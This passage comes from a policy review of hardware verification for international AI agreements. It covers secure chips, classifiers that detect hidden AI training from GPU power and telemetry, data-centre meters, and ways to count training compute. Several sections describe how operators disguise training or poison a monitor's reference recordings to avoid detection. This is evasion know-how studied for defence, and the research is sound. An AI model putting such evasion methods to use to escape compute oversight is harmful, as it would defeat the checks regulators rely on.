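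- Physical protection. Tamper Sec, a startup, has been developing defences that fit existing servers. Earendil, another startup, has been working on hardware that destroys itself when someone tampers with it.
- Signed records of training. Mithril Security and EQTY Lab have worked on software that uses the security features of existing processors to record how a developer trained a model. Nvidia had released an early version of the confidential computing it can build on by April 2025.
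- Location checks. Nvidia appears to offer these as an optional feature.
- Sensors outside the chip. Amodo Design supplied the current-sensing equipment and the Nvidia H200 used in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), and has set up a service called Side Channel Cloud with instrumented GPUs for security research. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) belongs to the same line of work.
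- Tests for an untrusted GPU. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores four ways to infer from a distance how heavily someone is using a chip, even when neither the chip nor its host computer is trustworthy.

The gateway and the embedded off-switches still existed only as designs. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration gateway in a few months, which would make it one of the cheapest prototypes not yet built.

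### What building teaches, and what it can lock in

Petrie and colleagues expect early deployments to expose major flaws in time to fix them. This is most plausible for the everyday burdens of running a mechanism. Of the 25 requirements that Petrie and Aarne set for flexHEG, nine concern the burden on AI developers, including cost, cooling, network delays and false alarms. They roughly estimate that a tolerable cost increase would be 1–2% typically and 5% if regulations required it. An analyst can estimate the price of an enclosure more easily than they can predict what happens when technicians have to replace a failed part inside it.

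FlexHEG itself provides little direct evidence. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* reports that the 2024 demonstration succeeded but doesn't mention any unexpected findings. A few months later, Petrie and Aarne named ease of integration as their main uncertainty. To reduce it, they proposed finding out how often accelerators need maintenance and exactly when their instructions change the contents of memory. Researchers can investigate both on existing machines.

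Commercial products provide better evidence. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who in 2020 used a laptop to break an Intel security module with a high security certification. Experts had approved the module and Intel had built and sold it, all without finding the flaw, which was discovered only when an outsider attacked a real device. Academics whom Baker and colleagues interviewed said that hardware companies rarely hire leading outside laboratories to attack their products. The flexHEG roadmap is also a little weak on this point, because it includes red teaming of the enclosure only "ideally" and of the processor only "if possible". Builders will learn about heat and cost from a prototype that nobody tries to break, but they will learn little about its security.

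The main objection to building now is that a prototype can lock in a poor design. Companies write software for it, standards bodies copy its interfaces, and a better design then has to replace one that already works. Petrie and colleagues say that early frameworks can shape a technology for decades. They mean this as a reason to begin, but it is equally true of bad frameworks. In their scenario, governments that suddenly need a treaty temporarily adopt whatever commercial system is already in data centres, even though its chips were made without international scrutiny. If that system relied on tamper-evident seals because they were quick to build, the treaty would depend on inspections that some members might refuse.

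Competition between several teams would reduce this danger, which is a point in favour of the DARPA model over a single research organisation. Open designs would also help, since outsiders could object before manufacturers had committed to a design. The danger seems small while prototypes are few and nobody depends on them. It grows once a law or a large contract requires a particular design. Petrie and colleagues recommend using export rules and government purchasing to create demand.

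## Can a monitor recognise AI training when the operator hides it?

Ansari noted in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested classifiers on disguised training. The best evidence at the time came from ordinary cloud computing, where classifiers had identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Ansari also found no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use.

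Three experiments have since tested monitors against deliberately disguised workloads. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, June 2026) used readings that GPUs already report. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, September) used a current sensor outside the chip. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November) used a similar sensor, but modelled only the operator's declared work and treated everything else as suspicious.

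| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Nine built-in readings, once a second | Supply current, 10 million samples a second | Supply current, about 200,000 samples a second |
| Hardware | Nine Nvidia GPU models, up to eight GPUs at once | One H200 | One H200 |
| Data | 1,404 runs, about 117 GPU-hours | 1,610 recordings of five seconds each | 62 runs, 23.4 hours |
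| Largest model trained | 70 billion weights | 21 billion weights | 168 million weights |
| Needs examples of training | Yes | Yes | Only to check that the monitor works |

### Why training leaves a trace

Training repeats a step with three phases. In the forward pass, the chip runs a batch of text through the model to get its predictions. In the backward pass, it calculates how changing each weight would affect the error. The optimiser update then adjusts the weights. Running a finished model to answer a question requires only forward passes.

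The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. At each layer, the forward pass does one large matrix multiplication, while the backward pass does two, one to find how that layer's weights should change and one to carry the error back to the previous layer. A model with 10 billion weights needs roughly 20 billion FLOP to process one token (a word or part of a word) in the forward pass and another 40 billion in the backward pass. Training on a token therefore takes about three times as much computation as running only the forward pass.

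Rahman and Tajdari argue that no disguise can remove the difference in energy use between training and inference. This is true for a given number of tokens, but the verifier usually doesn't know how many tokens the chip processed. A high energy reading could come from training or from inference on three times as many tokens. The timing of the workload's phases is more informative to a monitor than the total energy.

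The optimiser update is especially easy to spot. It does little arithmetic but moves a lot of data in and out of memory, so the arithmetic units mostly wait and the current drops. Gargiulo and Kulp found that this brief, deep dip was the clearest sign of training. The dip's frequencies also differ from those of an idle chip, so a monitor can tell an update from a pause.

Training on a large cluster also produces a slower cycle in power draw, which repeats about once a second. After each backward pass, the chips exchange results so that they all make the same update, and they draw less power while communicating than while computing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that the swing is large enough that grid operators already treat it as an engineering problem.

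Inference has two phases. In prefill, the chip processes the chatbot's prompt and does a lot of arithmetic at once, much as in the forward pass of training. In decoding, it produces the answer one token at a time and spends more of its time waiting for data from memory. A busy server also adds and drops requests continually, so its activity has no steady rhythm. A useful monitor has to flag training without flagging either phase, which has proved difficult for prefill.

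### Readings from the chip itself

The nine readings that Rahman and Tajdari used include power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Nvidia's management software already reports them without slowing the chip, and they don't reveal the model or its data. Of the 1,404 runs, 867 were training, 421 of them disguised. The remaining 537 were inference or other work, such as cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and scientific simulation. The classifier was a random forest, which takes the most common answer from a large set of decision trees.

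The classifier was 98.2% accurate overall and wrongly flagged 3.06% of non-training work. If that error rate applied evenly to 30-second windows, a chip doing no training would trigger nearly four false alarms an hour. On undisguised work, the classifier was close to perfect, even on a GPU model absent from its training data.

Rahman and Tajdari then ran five rounds in which they invented disguises to fool the current classifier, measured how well these worked, and retrained the classifier on them. The disguises fell into 20 families, which included changing how busy the chip appeared, imitating other programs, and mixing training with inference. New disguises often worked at first. Some from the second round, for example, escaped the original classifier every time. After retraining, the classifier caught every disguise it had examples of.

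A verifier can't count on having examples of an operator's disguise, so the more useful test leaves one family of disguises out of the training data and checks whether the classifier catches it. Average accuracy on these unseen disguises was 92%. The hardest came from the fifth round, in which the evader could study the previous classifier's inner workings. The retrained classifier caught between 43% and 87% of those.

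The fifth round may be closer to the normal case than Rahman and Tajdari suggest. They call it a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer stealing the regulator's classifier, but a state would probably insist on inspecting any monitoring software before allowing it into its data centres. They have also published theirs so that others can attack it. A verifier who uses this approach should expect the operator to know the classifier well.

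They also conclude that defenders have a structural advantage, but their results only partly support this. A new disguise could work until the verifier learns about it, which might never happen. If the verifier stored its readings, it could run a better classifier over them later and discover a violation after several months. That might deter a state that wants to stay in a treaty, but it would come too late to stop the training.

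The results for several GPUs are more encouraging. On machines with up to eight data-centre GPUs, the classifier caught at least 99.6% of training under each of four disguises it had not been trained on. Chips that train together have to exchange data in characteristic ways, so the operator has more to hide. Any run large enough to interest a regulator would also use many GPUs, but it might use 100,000, far more than the eight tested here.

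All of this depends on genuine readings. On current GPUs, someone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the built-in counters, according to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*. A monitor would therefore need readings that the chip signs and the operator can't alter.

### A sensor on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp avoided that dependence by placing a probe, which the verifier could own, around the GPU's power cables. The probe picks up the magnetic field created by changes in the current. They recorded 17 open-weight AI models during inference and three ordinary kinds of training, along with 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

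The sensor doesn't have to be fast. Nearly all the useful signal lay below 20 kilohertz, and accuracy was still about 95% when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one sample in 256. Cheap sensors might therefore be good enough, which matters if a verifier needs thousands.

They also recorded 680 traces of disguised training. A classifier trained on three of the four disguises caught the fourth at least 99% of the time, except when the fourth combined inference with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a way to fine-tune a model by training a small set of added weights. LoRA's updates are short, so they leave less of a trace. Estimates of the detection rate for this disguise ranged from 48% to 88% because the results varied so much from model to model.

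Adding a rule to detect the dip of an optimiser update raised detection to at least 98%. This figure deserves less weight than the others because Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule after seeing which disguise had evaded the classifier. They also tuned it to cause no false alarms on their original recordings, but it did cause some when they tuned it on some recordings and tested it on others.

Rahman and Tajdari also found LoRA the hardest kind of training to recognise. This is a fairly small problem for rules about very large training runs, since LoRA adjusts an existing model and is a poor way to build a new one. It is more serious for an agreement that forbids all training at a site, because fine-tuning can add dangerous abilities to an existing model.

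The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69% for the models that Gargiulo and Kulp measured. On a cluster of 100,000 H100s at $30,000 each, a 50% slowdown would waste the equivalent of $1.5 billion in chips. A company would hate to lose that much, but a government that badly wanted a secret model might accept it.

### Looking for anything undeclared

The two classifiers need examples of what the verifier wants to catch. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggested that the verifier instead record permitted work on the operator's own chips and later flag anything that looks different. Kimpson found no earlier test of this idea with sensors outside the chip.

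The declared work in Kimpson's experiment was prefill, decoding and idling, all with one small language model. The monitor repeatedly splits recordings of this work at random until each five-second window is isolated. Unusual windows take fewer splits to isolate, so they get higher scores. Kimpson then used separate recordings of declared work to set a threshold that 95% of their windows stayed below. To avoid reacting to every unusual window, the monitor raises an alarm only when three out of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

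With good recordings, the monitor flagged at least 99.9% of windows that contained hidden training under each of five kinds of disguise, although it had no examples of training. Kimpson also hid 188 short episodes of training within inference, lasting from five seconds to four minutes. The monitor detected all of them, typically after three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Kimpson's count includes 47 episodes in which an alarm was already on when the training began. Including them seems reasonable, since an inspector would already be looking, but it means that there were fewer than 188 separate detections.

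The result doesn't show that this approach is better than a classifier. Kimpson did not include the LoRA disguise that had caused the most trouble in the two earlier experiments, and did not tune any disguise to beat the monitor. The margin was also thin. The least suspicious window of the best-hidden training run scored 0.658, against a threshold of 0.629 that could have been as high as 0.641 with slightly different recordings.

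An alarm from this monitor means only that the chip did something undeclared. Harmless non-AI work kept it in alarm 99.8% of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which starts an investigation and may have an innocent explanation. The monitor could suit a treaty under which a few sites agree to run a short list of approved models. A public cloud company can't list in advance everything its customers will run, so it would probably need a classifier.

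### When the reference recording is wrong

The approach depends on recordings of permitted work, known as the reference. The monitor learns what declared work looks like from one set of recordings, and the other set determines the threshold. These two uses can fail in different ways.

If inspectors record a chip while it generates answers but forget to record it while idle, the monitor flags idleness as suspicious. When Kimpson tried this, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. This makes the monitor useless, but the fault is easy to notice.

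Suppose the inspectors left idleness out of the first set but included it in the second. The idle windows would still get high scores. Because the threshold has to be above 95% of the scores in the second set, these high scores would raise it above the scores of hidden training as well. In Kimpson's test, the threshold rose from 0.629 to 0.786, and the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no false alarms, so on a normal day it would have looked even better than the working version.

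A dishonest operator could cause the same failure by training while the inspectors record. The threshold is set so that 5% of the second set exceeds it. Once training makes up about 5% of that set, the threshold rises into the range of training scores, and the monitor stopped detecting the best-hidden run at this point. Training in the first set would instead make the monitor classify training as normal. The verifier would see no extra alarms in either case.

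Kimpson's remedy is to give the monitor some known training from time to time and check that it responds. The monitor that missed all 188 episodes flagged only 0.17% of ordinary, undisguised training, so a single test would have exposed it. But testing with ordinary training doesn't always work. When a little training had contaminated the threshold, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training while missing the best-hidden run. The tests therefore still need examples of training disguised as a cheat would disguise it.

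The verifier also has to witness the reference recording. Kimpson points to a similar problem in nuclear disarmament, where inspectors can check warheads against a template but must first establish that the template came from a real warhead. The verifier must repeat the recording on several days, because a reference from a single session wrongly flagged 29% of ordinary decoding from other days.

Kimpson's results suggest that a classifier that detects AI training with 97% accuracy in one laboratory may not be reliable in another. Kimpson tested the two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published, using the same type of GPU and the same type of probe. The one trained on examples of disguised training caught the hidden runs but also flagged every window of prefill as training. This is a little surprising, because Gargiulo and Kulp's own examples of inference consisted only of prefill,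 in which the model reads the prompt, with no decoding. The other classifier flagged only 2.4% of prefill but missed the best-hidden run entirely.

### False alarms across 100,000 chips

If each of 100,000 GPUs produced one false alarm every 8.8 hours, the verifier would receive about 11,400 an hour, or roughly three every second, which is more than any inspectorate could investigate.

The real rate could be much lower or much higher. The chip was idle for 8.35 of those 8.8 hours, and the false alarm occurred during that time. Kimpson's monitor watched decoding for only 0.475 hours, or about 28 minutes, and raised no alarm. When an event hasn't happened in *t* hours, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/*t*, so the limit here is 6.3 alarms an hour. At that limit, 100,000 busy GPUs would produce 630,000 alarms an hour, and the experiment was too short to rule this out.

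The calculation also assumes that the verifier treats each chip separately, which would waste information, because a large training run uses thousands of chips at the same time. Suppose each chip independently raises a false alarm once every 8.8 hours on average, and each alarm lasts ten seconds. In a group of 1,000 chips, an average of 0.3 would then be raising a false alarm at any moment. If the verifier investigated only when at least ten chips in a group raised alarms together, false alarms across all 100,000 chips would trigger an investigation about once every 160 years. A real training run would probably set off alarms on most chips in a group.

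The assumption that false alarms occur independently is weak, because thousands of chips change their behaviour at once when an operator installs new software or starts serving a new model. If the new pattern isn't in the reference, they will all trigger alarms together, as they would for training. Nobody has published measurements of how often this would happen in a working data centre.

### One meter for a whole data centre

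A meter on a building's power supply picks up the chips' combined signal. Kimpson and colleagues studied whether such a meter could detect the once-a-second rhythm of a large training run. The rhythm drifts when chips overheat or network links slow down, and an operator could also disturb it on purpose. To account for this, the researchers used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that tracks a faint signal as its frequency changes.

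The study had no measurements from a real cluster, so it used simulated power data. When the operator did not try to hide training, the method caught at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter would need to take at least two readings a second, much faster than a normal electricity meter reports.

They then simulated eight kinds of disguise, most of which barely helped. The strongest hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute windows, but a training run lasts for days or months, so the verifier can combine weak evidence from many windows. For each window, the method calculates *p*, the chance that innocent work would produce a rhythm at least as strong as the one observed. It converts *p* into a score of 1/(2√*p*), multiplies the scores together and raises an alarm if the product reaches 1,000. A window with *p* = 0.01 scores 5, so five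 such windows in a row would raise the product from 1 to 3,125. Innocent work scores 1 per window on average, so if the windows are independent, the chance that it will ever trigger the alarm is at most one in a thousand.

After a day, this test had caught 87% of the best-hidden runs. For nearly all of the other 13%, the evidence didn't grow over time, so watching for longer would not have helped. But in a real experiment with a very small language model, the strongest disguise needed 93% more computation to reach the same quality. Nobody knows whether the increase would be similar for a frontier model.

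The false-alarm rate looks far more manageable than for separate chips. If the verifier restarted the test every day, each site would produce a false alarm about once every two or three years. This figure comes from a simulation, and Kimpson and colleagues devised the inference part themselves without checking it against real data. Sources other than training, such as large batches of inference and the chips' power-management circuits, also produce a regular rhythm. Equipment that smooths a data centre's power draw to protect the grid could hide the training rhythm completely, in which case the verifier would have to put the meter closer to the chips.

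The meter can't measure how large a training run is either. If an agreement allows small runs, the verifier would detect their rhythms too and need another way to tell them from a forbidden large one. Total power use doesn't solve this, because *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that it only weakly constrains the amount of hidden computation. The rhythm may also help find chips that no monitor covers. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) reports that training can be told from inference further upstream, on the electricity grid.

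### Reinforcement learning mixes training with inference

So far, the question has been whether a monitor can separate training from inference, but much of modern AI development combines them. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to problems, a program grades the answers, and the developer trains the model on the results. Writing the answers is inference, and it often takes most of the time. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour et al., 2026) reports that it took 49% of the time in each step in one run and 58% in another with longer answers. *BatchGen* (2026) puts it at 60–80% of training time.

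What a monitor would detect depends on how the developer arranges the work. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang, 2026), a paper from Nvidia, describes three arrangements. The same GPUs can alternate between writing answers and training. Two groups of GPUs can do one job each and wait for each other. Or the two groups can work at the same time, with the training group using answers that the other has already finished.

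Training is probably easiest for a monitor to recognise when chips alternate between generating outputs and training, because every chip regularly runs backward passes and updates. It is harder when separate groups of chips do the two jobs. In the version that *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes, the generating group runs continuously and pauses only to load new weights. A monitor on one of those chips would correctly report inference, even though the chip was working for a training run. Regular deliveries of new weights might reveal the group's role, but a sensor that measures only current would not necessarily detect them. The agreement would have to specify whether such use counts as training, since no classifier can decide that.

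A fourth arrangement runs both jobs on each chip at once. *CTRL* (2026) reports that this kept four H100s active 96% of the time, compared with 83% when two generated text and two trained. Developers therefore have a good commercial reason to adopt it, and each chip's signal would then mix the two jobs. The closest evidence on detection comes from Kimpson, whose monitor flagged every window when training and inference shared a GPU, but the permitted work in that test was only inference. If the agreement permitted some reinforcement learning, the monitor's reference would have to include training, which would stop it from detecting hidden training.

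Ordinary efforts to save electricity could also interfere with monitoring. Sharma and colleagues adjust the chips' clock speeds separately for writing and training, and fixed settings saved up to 28% of the GPUs' energy with little loss of speed. Their controller changes the speeds while the job runs. This would alter the power signal even if the operator had nothing to hide, and a reference from before the change might no longer match.

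Reinforcement learning also weakens the case for allowing fast links only within small groups of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests such a limit, with groups of perhaps 128 chips. A forum post, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, argues that most reinforcement learning could continue under such limits because it needs little communication and consists largely of inference. This argument is plausible, so a rule against training can't rely on link speeds alone.

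### What needs a trial in a working data centre

Study has answered the easier half of the question. Ordinary training on a single GPU is easy to recognise from several kinds of signal, using simple statistical methods and sensors that can be cheap and fairly slow. Operators can disguise training, but this usually makes it much slower or less efficient. Classifiers are still unreliable against good disguises that were absent from their training data. Researchers established most of this in about seven months, on existing hardware and without first building a secure monitor.

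Some of the remaining work could also be done in a laboratory. With a modest number of GPUs, researchers could test Kimpson's monitor against the LoRA disguise and against operators who adapt to it, or record reinforcement learning in each of its arrangements. The existing recordings and much of the code are public, so outsiders can look for disguises that the original researchers missed.

A laboratory can't produce enough ordinary data to measure how often monitors raise false alarms. Suppose that inspectors could investigate ten alarms a day across 100,000 GPUs. Together those GPUs run for 2.4 million hours a day, so the monitors could raise at most one false alarm per 240,000 GPU-hours. Showing with 95% confidence that they met this limit would take about 720,000 GPU-hours without a false alarm, which is 82 years on one GPU or a month on 1,000. Even then, the result would apply only to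 the mix of work those GPUs were doing.

A trial would also show how often many chips raise alarms at the same time, how quickly a reference goes out of date, and whether the rhythm seen in the simulations appears on a real meter. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure training on many GPUs with an external meter but did not have the hardware. Most academic groups can't afford it, so a data-centre operator would have to take part.

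A trial could test the monitor with the help of an honest operator. A separate team could hide training jobs at times unknown to the people running the monitor, so that the trial measured both detection and false alarms. Because it would use ordinary sensors and chips, the trial could begin before anyone had built a tamper-resistant device. It would count as study by most definitions, though it would need the budget and cooperation that a prototype usually needs.

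## Can the compute used in training be counted reliably?

A count of training compute can go wrong in three ways. The meter can measure something other than what the rule limits, the operator can falsify the reading, or the total can leave out some of the chips. Solving one of these problems does little to solve the others. For example, an accurate meter that can't be falsified will still undercount if it covers only half of a cluster.

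### What to count

Developers usually estimate training compute with a simple rule:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model takes about 6ND FLOP, where N is the number of weights (also called parameters) and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of six comes from two operations per weight per token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. A model with 1 trillion weights and 16.7 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 10²⁶ FLOP. If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, N includes only those.

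A verifier could estimate training compute from the model's parameter count (N) and the number of training tokens (D). But the developer supplies both figures, so the verifier wants an independent measurement from the hardware.

Suppose the developer trains this model on 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they average 40% of their peak. Together they do 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second and finish in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A meter that counted only clock cycles and assumed peak speed throughout would report 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 2.5 times the true figure.

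With an overestimate like this, an honest developer's run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would appear to break a limit of 10²⁶. The verifier could correct for typical utilisation by multiplying every reading by 0.4, but would then miss a fifth of the computation done by a developer who reached 50%.

The other possible metrics have different faults:

| Metric | What it shows | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
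| Clock cycles | How long the chip was running | The clock keeps going while the chip waits |
| Arithmetic operations | The work itself, in nearly the unit that laws use | Includes repeated and pointless work |
| Memory traffic | How much data the chip moved to and from its memory | The traffic per operation varies with the job |
| Interconnect traffic | Which chips worked together | Depends on how the developer divides up the model |
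| Energy | How much work was physically possible | The energy per operation varies widely |

Memory traffic is a poor substitute for counting operations. Multiplying two square tables of numbers with n rows takes about 2n³ operations but moves only about 3n² numbers, so the chip does about 670 operations per number moved when n is 1,000 and about 6,700 when n is 10,000. A verifier who saw only the traffic could misjudge the operation count by a factor of ten, even if no one was trying to cheat. Interconnect traffic is an even poorer substitute, though it helps establish which chips belong to the same run.

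Arithmetic operations are the natural unit for measuring training compute. According to Ansari, the H100 already has counters for them, as well as for instructions, memory accesses and traffic between chips. But the rule has to specify which operations count. Developers who are short of memory often discard results from the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. This can raise the total from the usual estimate of 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, to about 8ND. A hardware counter would then show a third more operations than the usual formula gives for the same model.

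### Smaller numbers, faster chips

Chips calculate faster when they use fewer bits for each number. According to Kimpson and colleagues' study of power draw, Nvidia's A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit floating-point numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit integers. At ordinary 32-bit precision, without its specialised matrix circuits, its peak is 19.5 trillion.

Suppose the developer in the example switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the speed of every chip. The model still needs 10²⁶ operations, but training takes only two weeks. A clock-cycle meter that still assumed 16-bit speeds would report half as many operations as before. An operation counter would be correct if it recorded every format.

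The count also depends on how the rule is worded. A US executive order in force until January 2025 counted both integer and floating-point operations. The EU's threshold mentions only floating-point operations, so someone reading it literally could leave out 8-bit integer work. The gap is probably small for now, since Kimpson and colleagues do not consider integer arithmetic a viable way to train a frontier model from scratch.

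One remedy is to weight each operation by the number of bits it uses. American export rules already rate chips by a similar measure, total processing performance, which multiplies operations per second by the number of bits. Koopmanschap and Barten mention it as an alternative unit for thresholds. An A100 scores 4,992 with either 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so an operator gains nothing by switching formats. But a developer that learned to train equally good models with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers would halve its official total.

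### How much work could the energy have paid for?

Energy is attractive to measure because a verifier can put its own meter on the power cable. Every operation uses some energy, so the total used sets an upper limit on how many operations the chip could have done. Kimpson and colleagues worked out how tight that limit is.

The relationship between energy use and the number of operations turned out to be loose. Across formats and input values, the energy per operation on an A100 ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules, a factor of 25. Most of the spread came from the number format. But even when the verifier knew that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, the energy per operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mainly because some numbers take more energy to multiply than others.

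Kimpson and colleagues define β as the largest amount of hidden work that the energy reading can't rule out, as a share of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared format. If the declared work uses a share *h* of the chip's capacity, their A100 measurements give roughly:

β = the smaller of 2.14*h* + 0.26 and 2(1 − *h*)

The first expression is the energy limit, which grows with *h* because more declared work means more uncertainty about how much energy that work should have used. The second is the time left on the chip, doubled because hidden 8-bit work can run twice as fast as declared 16-bit work. The two are equal when *h* is 0.42, where β reaches its maximum of 1.16. In the worst case, the meter can't rule out an amount of hidden work greater than the chip's full capacity in the declared format.

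This is a cautious upper limit, and perhaps no real job could reach it. In an experiment, Kimpson and colleagues hid 41% of a chip's capacity. They did not show how the limit would change for a whole data centre. The least resource-intensive hidden operations they measured multiplied zeros, which is useless for training.

If the verifier re-runs the declared work on its own hardware and knows the operator's clock speed, the upper limit falls to about 0.34. Without the clock speed it stays near 1, and nobody yet has a secure way to read the clock from outside. The limit falls to 0.059 only if the verifier also assumes that the hidden work resembles the tested parts of a real language model and that the chip was already warmed up. Energy readings are therefore useful for checking another meter, but are a poor way to count compute by themselves.

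### A meter that signs its readings

O'Gara and colleagues would ideally collect a meter's readings in a protected area of the chip and sign them with its private key. To cover a month of training, the meter might work like this:

1. The verifier records each chip's public key and starting count. The count can only go up, and it survives a restart.
2. The counter adds up the chip's operations, separately for each number format.
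3. Every hour, the protected area reads the counter, adds the time and a report number, and signs the result.
4. The verifier checks the signature, makes sure that no report number is missing, and subtracts the previous count from the new one.

In the example, each chip would report about 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. Over 29 days it would send 694 reports totaling 10²¹ operations. If a report went missing, the verifier could assume that the chip had run at peak speed and count 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations for that hour, so hiding a report would add more to the operator's total than sending it.

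The count must survive a restart, or the operator could erase it by switching the machine off. No current GPU meets this requirement. According to Monfared and colleagues' *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, even the H100 has no sealed log of its own use.

Ansari compares three architectures for on-chip metering. One uses the security blocks of the embedded off-switch. These blocks would deduct from an allowance as the chip works. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. But they are exposed across the chip's surface, with no single barrier around them.

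This design could limit a chip's computation without requiring the chip to report it. If a regulator had permitted one chip to perform 10²¹ operations, it would know that the chip had done no more than that, but not whether the owner had used the whole allowance, or for what.

Another architecture puts the meter in a guarantee processor inside one sealed enclosure. The enclosure is easier to strengthen than thousands of scattered blocks, but an attacker who gets through it defeats the whole system. Engineers can draw on open-source designs for the root of trust, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra.

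The cheapest option is to reuse the counters already on chips. Ansari considers it the weakest because engineers designed those counters for debugging software, and firmware can access them. Ansari suggests using them for domestic regulation with cooperative providers, and using the enclosed processor where the stakes are higher.

Adding a meter through firmware is the cheap option, but it depends on the chip maker. Secure boot prevents an outside team from writing a meter for Nvidia's chips and installing it without Nvidia's approval. Nvidia would have to write or approve the code, and it has little commercial reason to do so unless a customer or a government asks.

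### Timing puzzles on a chip that nobody trusts

Monfared and colleagues look for evidence that doesn't depend on the chip's honesty. The verifier sends the GPU a puzzle that takes a known amount of work, checks the answer, and times the reply. If the GPU is busy with something else, the reply should come late. They tested four kinds of puzzle:

- A search for an input that produces a sufficiently low output from a scrambling function. The GPU needs many guesses, but the verifier can check the winning one in a single step.
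- A multiplication of large matrices, which keeps the same circuits busy as AI work does.
- A long chain of squarings. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra processors can't speed it up.
- A memory test. The verifier fills much of the GPU's memory with random data and later, at an unpredictable moment, asks for a calculation that needs that data. If the operator has moved it elsewhere to make room for a model, the reply is slow.

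The verifier needs to check answers with far less compute than it takes to produce them, or it would need a GPU for every GPU it monitored. For the matrix puzzle, it can multiply the claimed answer by a random vector, multiply the same vector by the original matrices in turn, and compare the results. Monfared and colleagues used matrices with 32,768 rows, which take about 7 × 10¹³ operations to multiply. Five rounds of checking take roughly 1/2,000 as many operations, and a wrong answer has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing all five.

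Replies to the puzzles slowed down when a language model ran on the same GPU, and larger models caused longer delays. The memory test gave the clearest result. When an H100 held 60 gigabytes of random data for the test, moving that data out of the GPU's memory delayed the reply by more than 350 milliseconds. A model with 72 billion weights could not fit in memory beside the data, so the test detected it.

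The search puzzle is less precise than the squaring puzzle because its solving time depends on luck and is much less predictable. Its solving times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so a single slow reply means very little. Even an average of 100 replies typically has an error of 10%.

In a ten-minute trial, the three computing puzzles increased power consumption, took up memory and slowed the language model running alongside them. The memory test had almost no effect on power or speed, but it takes up 60 gigabytes, three-quarters of the memory of a standard H100, and few operators would give up that much.

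More importantly, none of these tests counts the operations in a training run. They measure how much of the GPU's capacity the puzzles leave for other work. Proving that a chip spent no more than 10% of its time on other work would require running puzzles for the other 90%. That might suit an agreement under which a country shuts down some of its chips, but it would be impractical for a working data centre.

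An operator could also have another chip solve the puzzles. Monfared and colleagues can tell GPU models apart by small rounding differences, but they can't distinguish one H100 from another. This limitation is acceptable in their threat model but would not be under a treaty, because an undeclared H100 could solve the puzzles while the declared one trained a model. They also haven't set thresholds or measured how often the tests give wrong results, so the approach is still some way from being a usable monitor.

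### Adding up the chips without counting twice

The total compute used by all of an operator's chips can show that no model exceeded the threshold only if that total is itself below the threshold. A large company may perform far more than 10²⁶ operations a month serving customers, so the verifier has to know which chips contributed to a model to work out how much compute went into training it.

Petrie and Aarne propose following the data. The guarantee processor on each chip keeps a log with a separate entry for every chip whose work could have influenced the data there:

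1. Each chip restarts and clears its memory. Its guarantee processor takes a new session number and sets its own count to zero.
2. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the guarantee processor attaches its whole log.
3. The receiving processor adds any chips that are new to its own log. Where a chip appears in both logs, it keeps the higher count.
4. When the finished model leaves the cluster, the processor issues a signed certificate with the log.

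The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, the log lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which add up to the correct total of 3,000.

A log for 1 million chips would take up only about 30 megabytes, compared with the gigabytes that chips normally exchange. A full record of the computation would be much larger. Petrie and Aarne estimate that 100,000 chips would add about a gigabyte to it every second.

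The log would usually overstate the total because it counts all the work a chip has done since its last restart, including any that did not contribute to the model. It can also miss work whose results a chip never passes on, such as failed attempts at writing training examples. This gap seems fairly minor, because a later message from the same chip would bring its count up to date.

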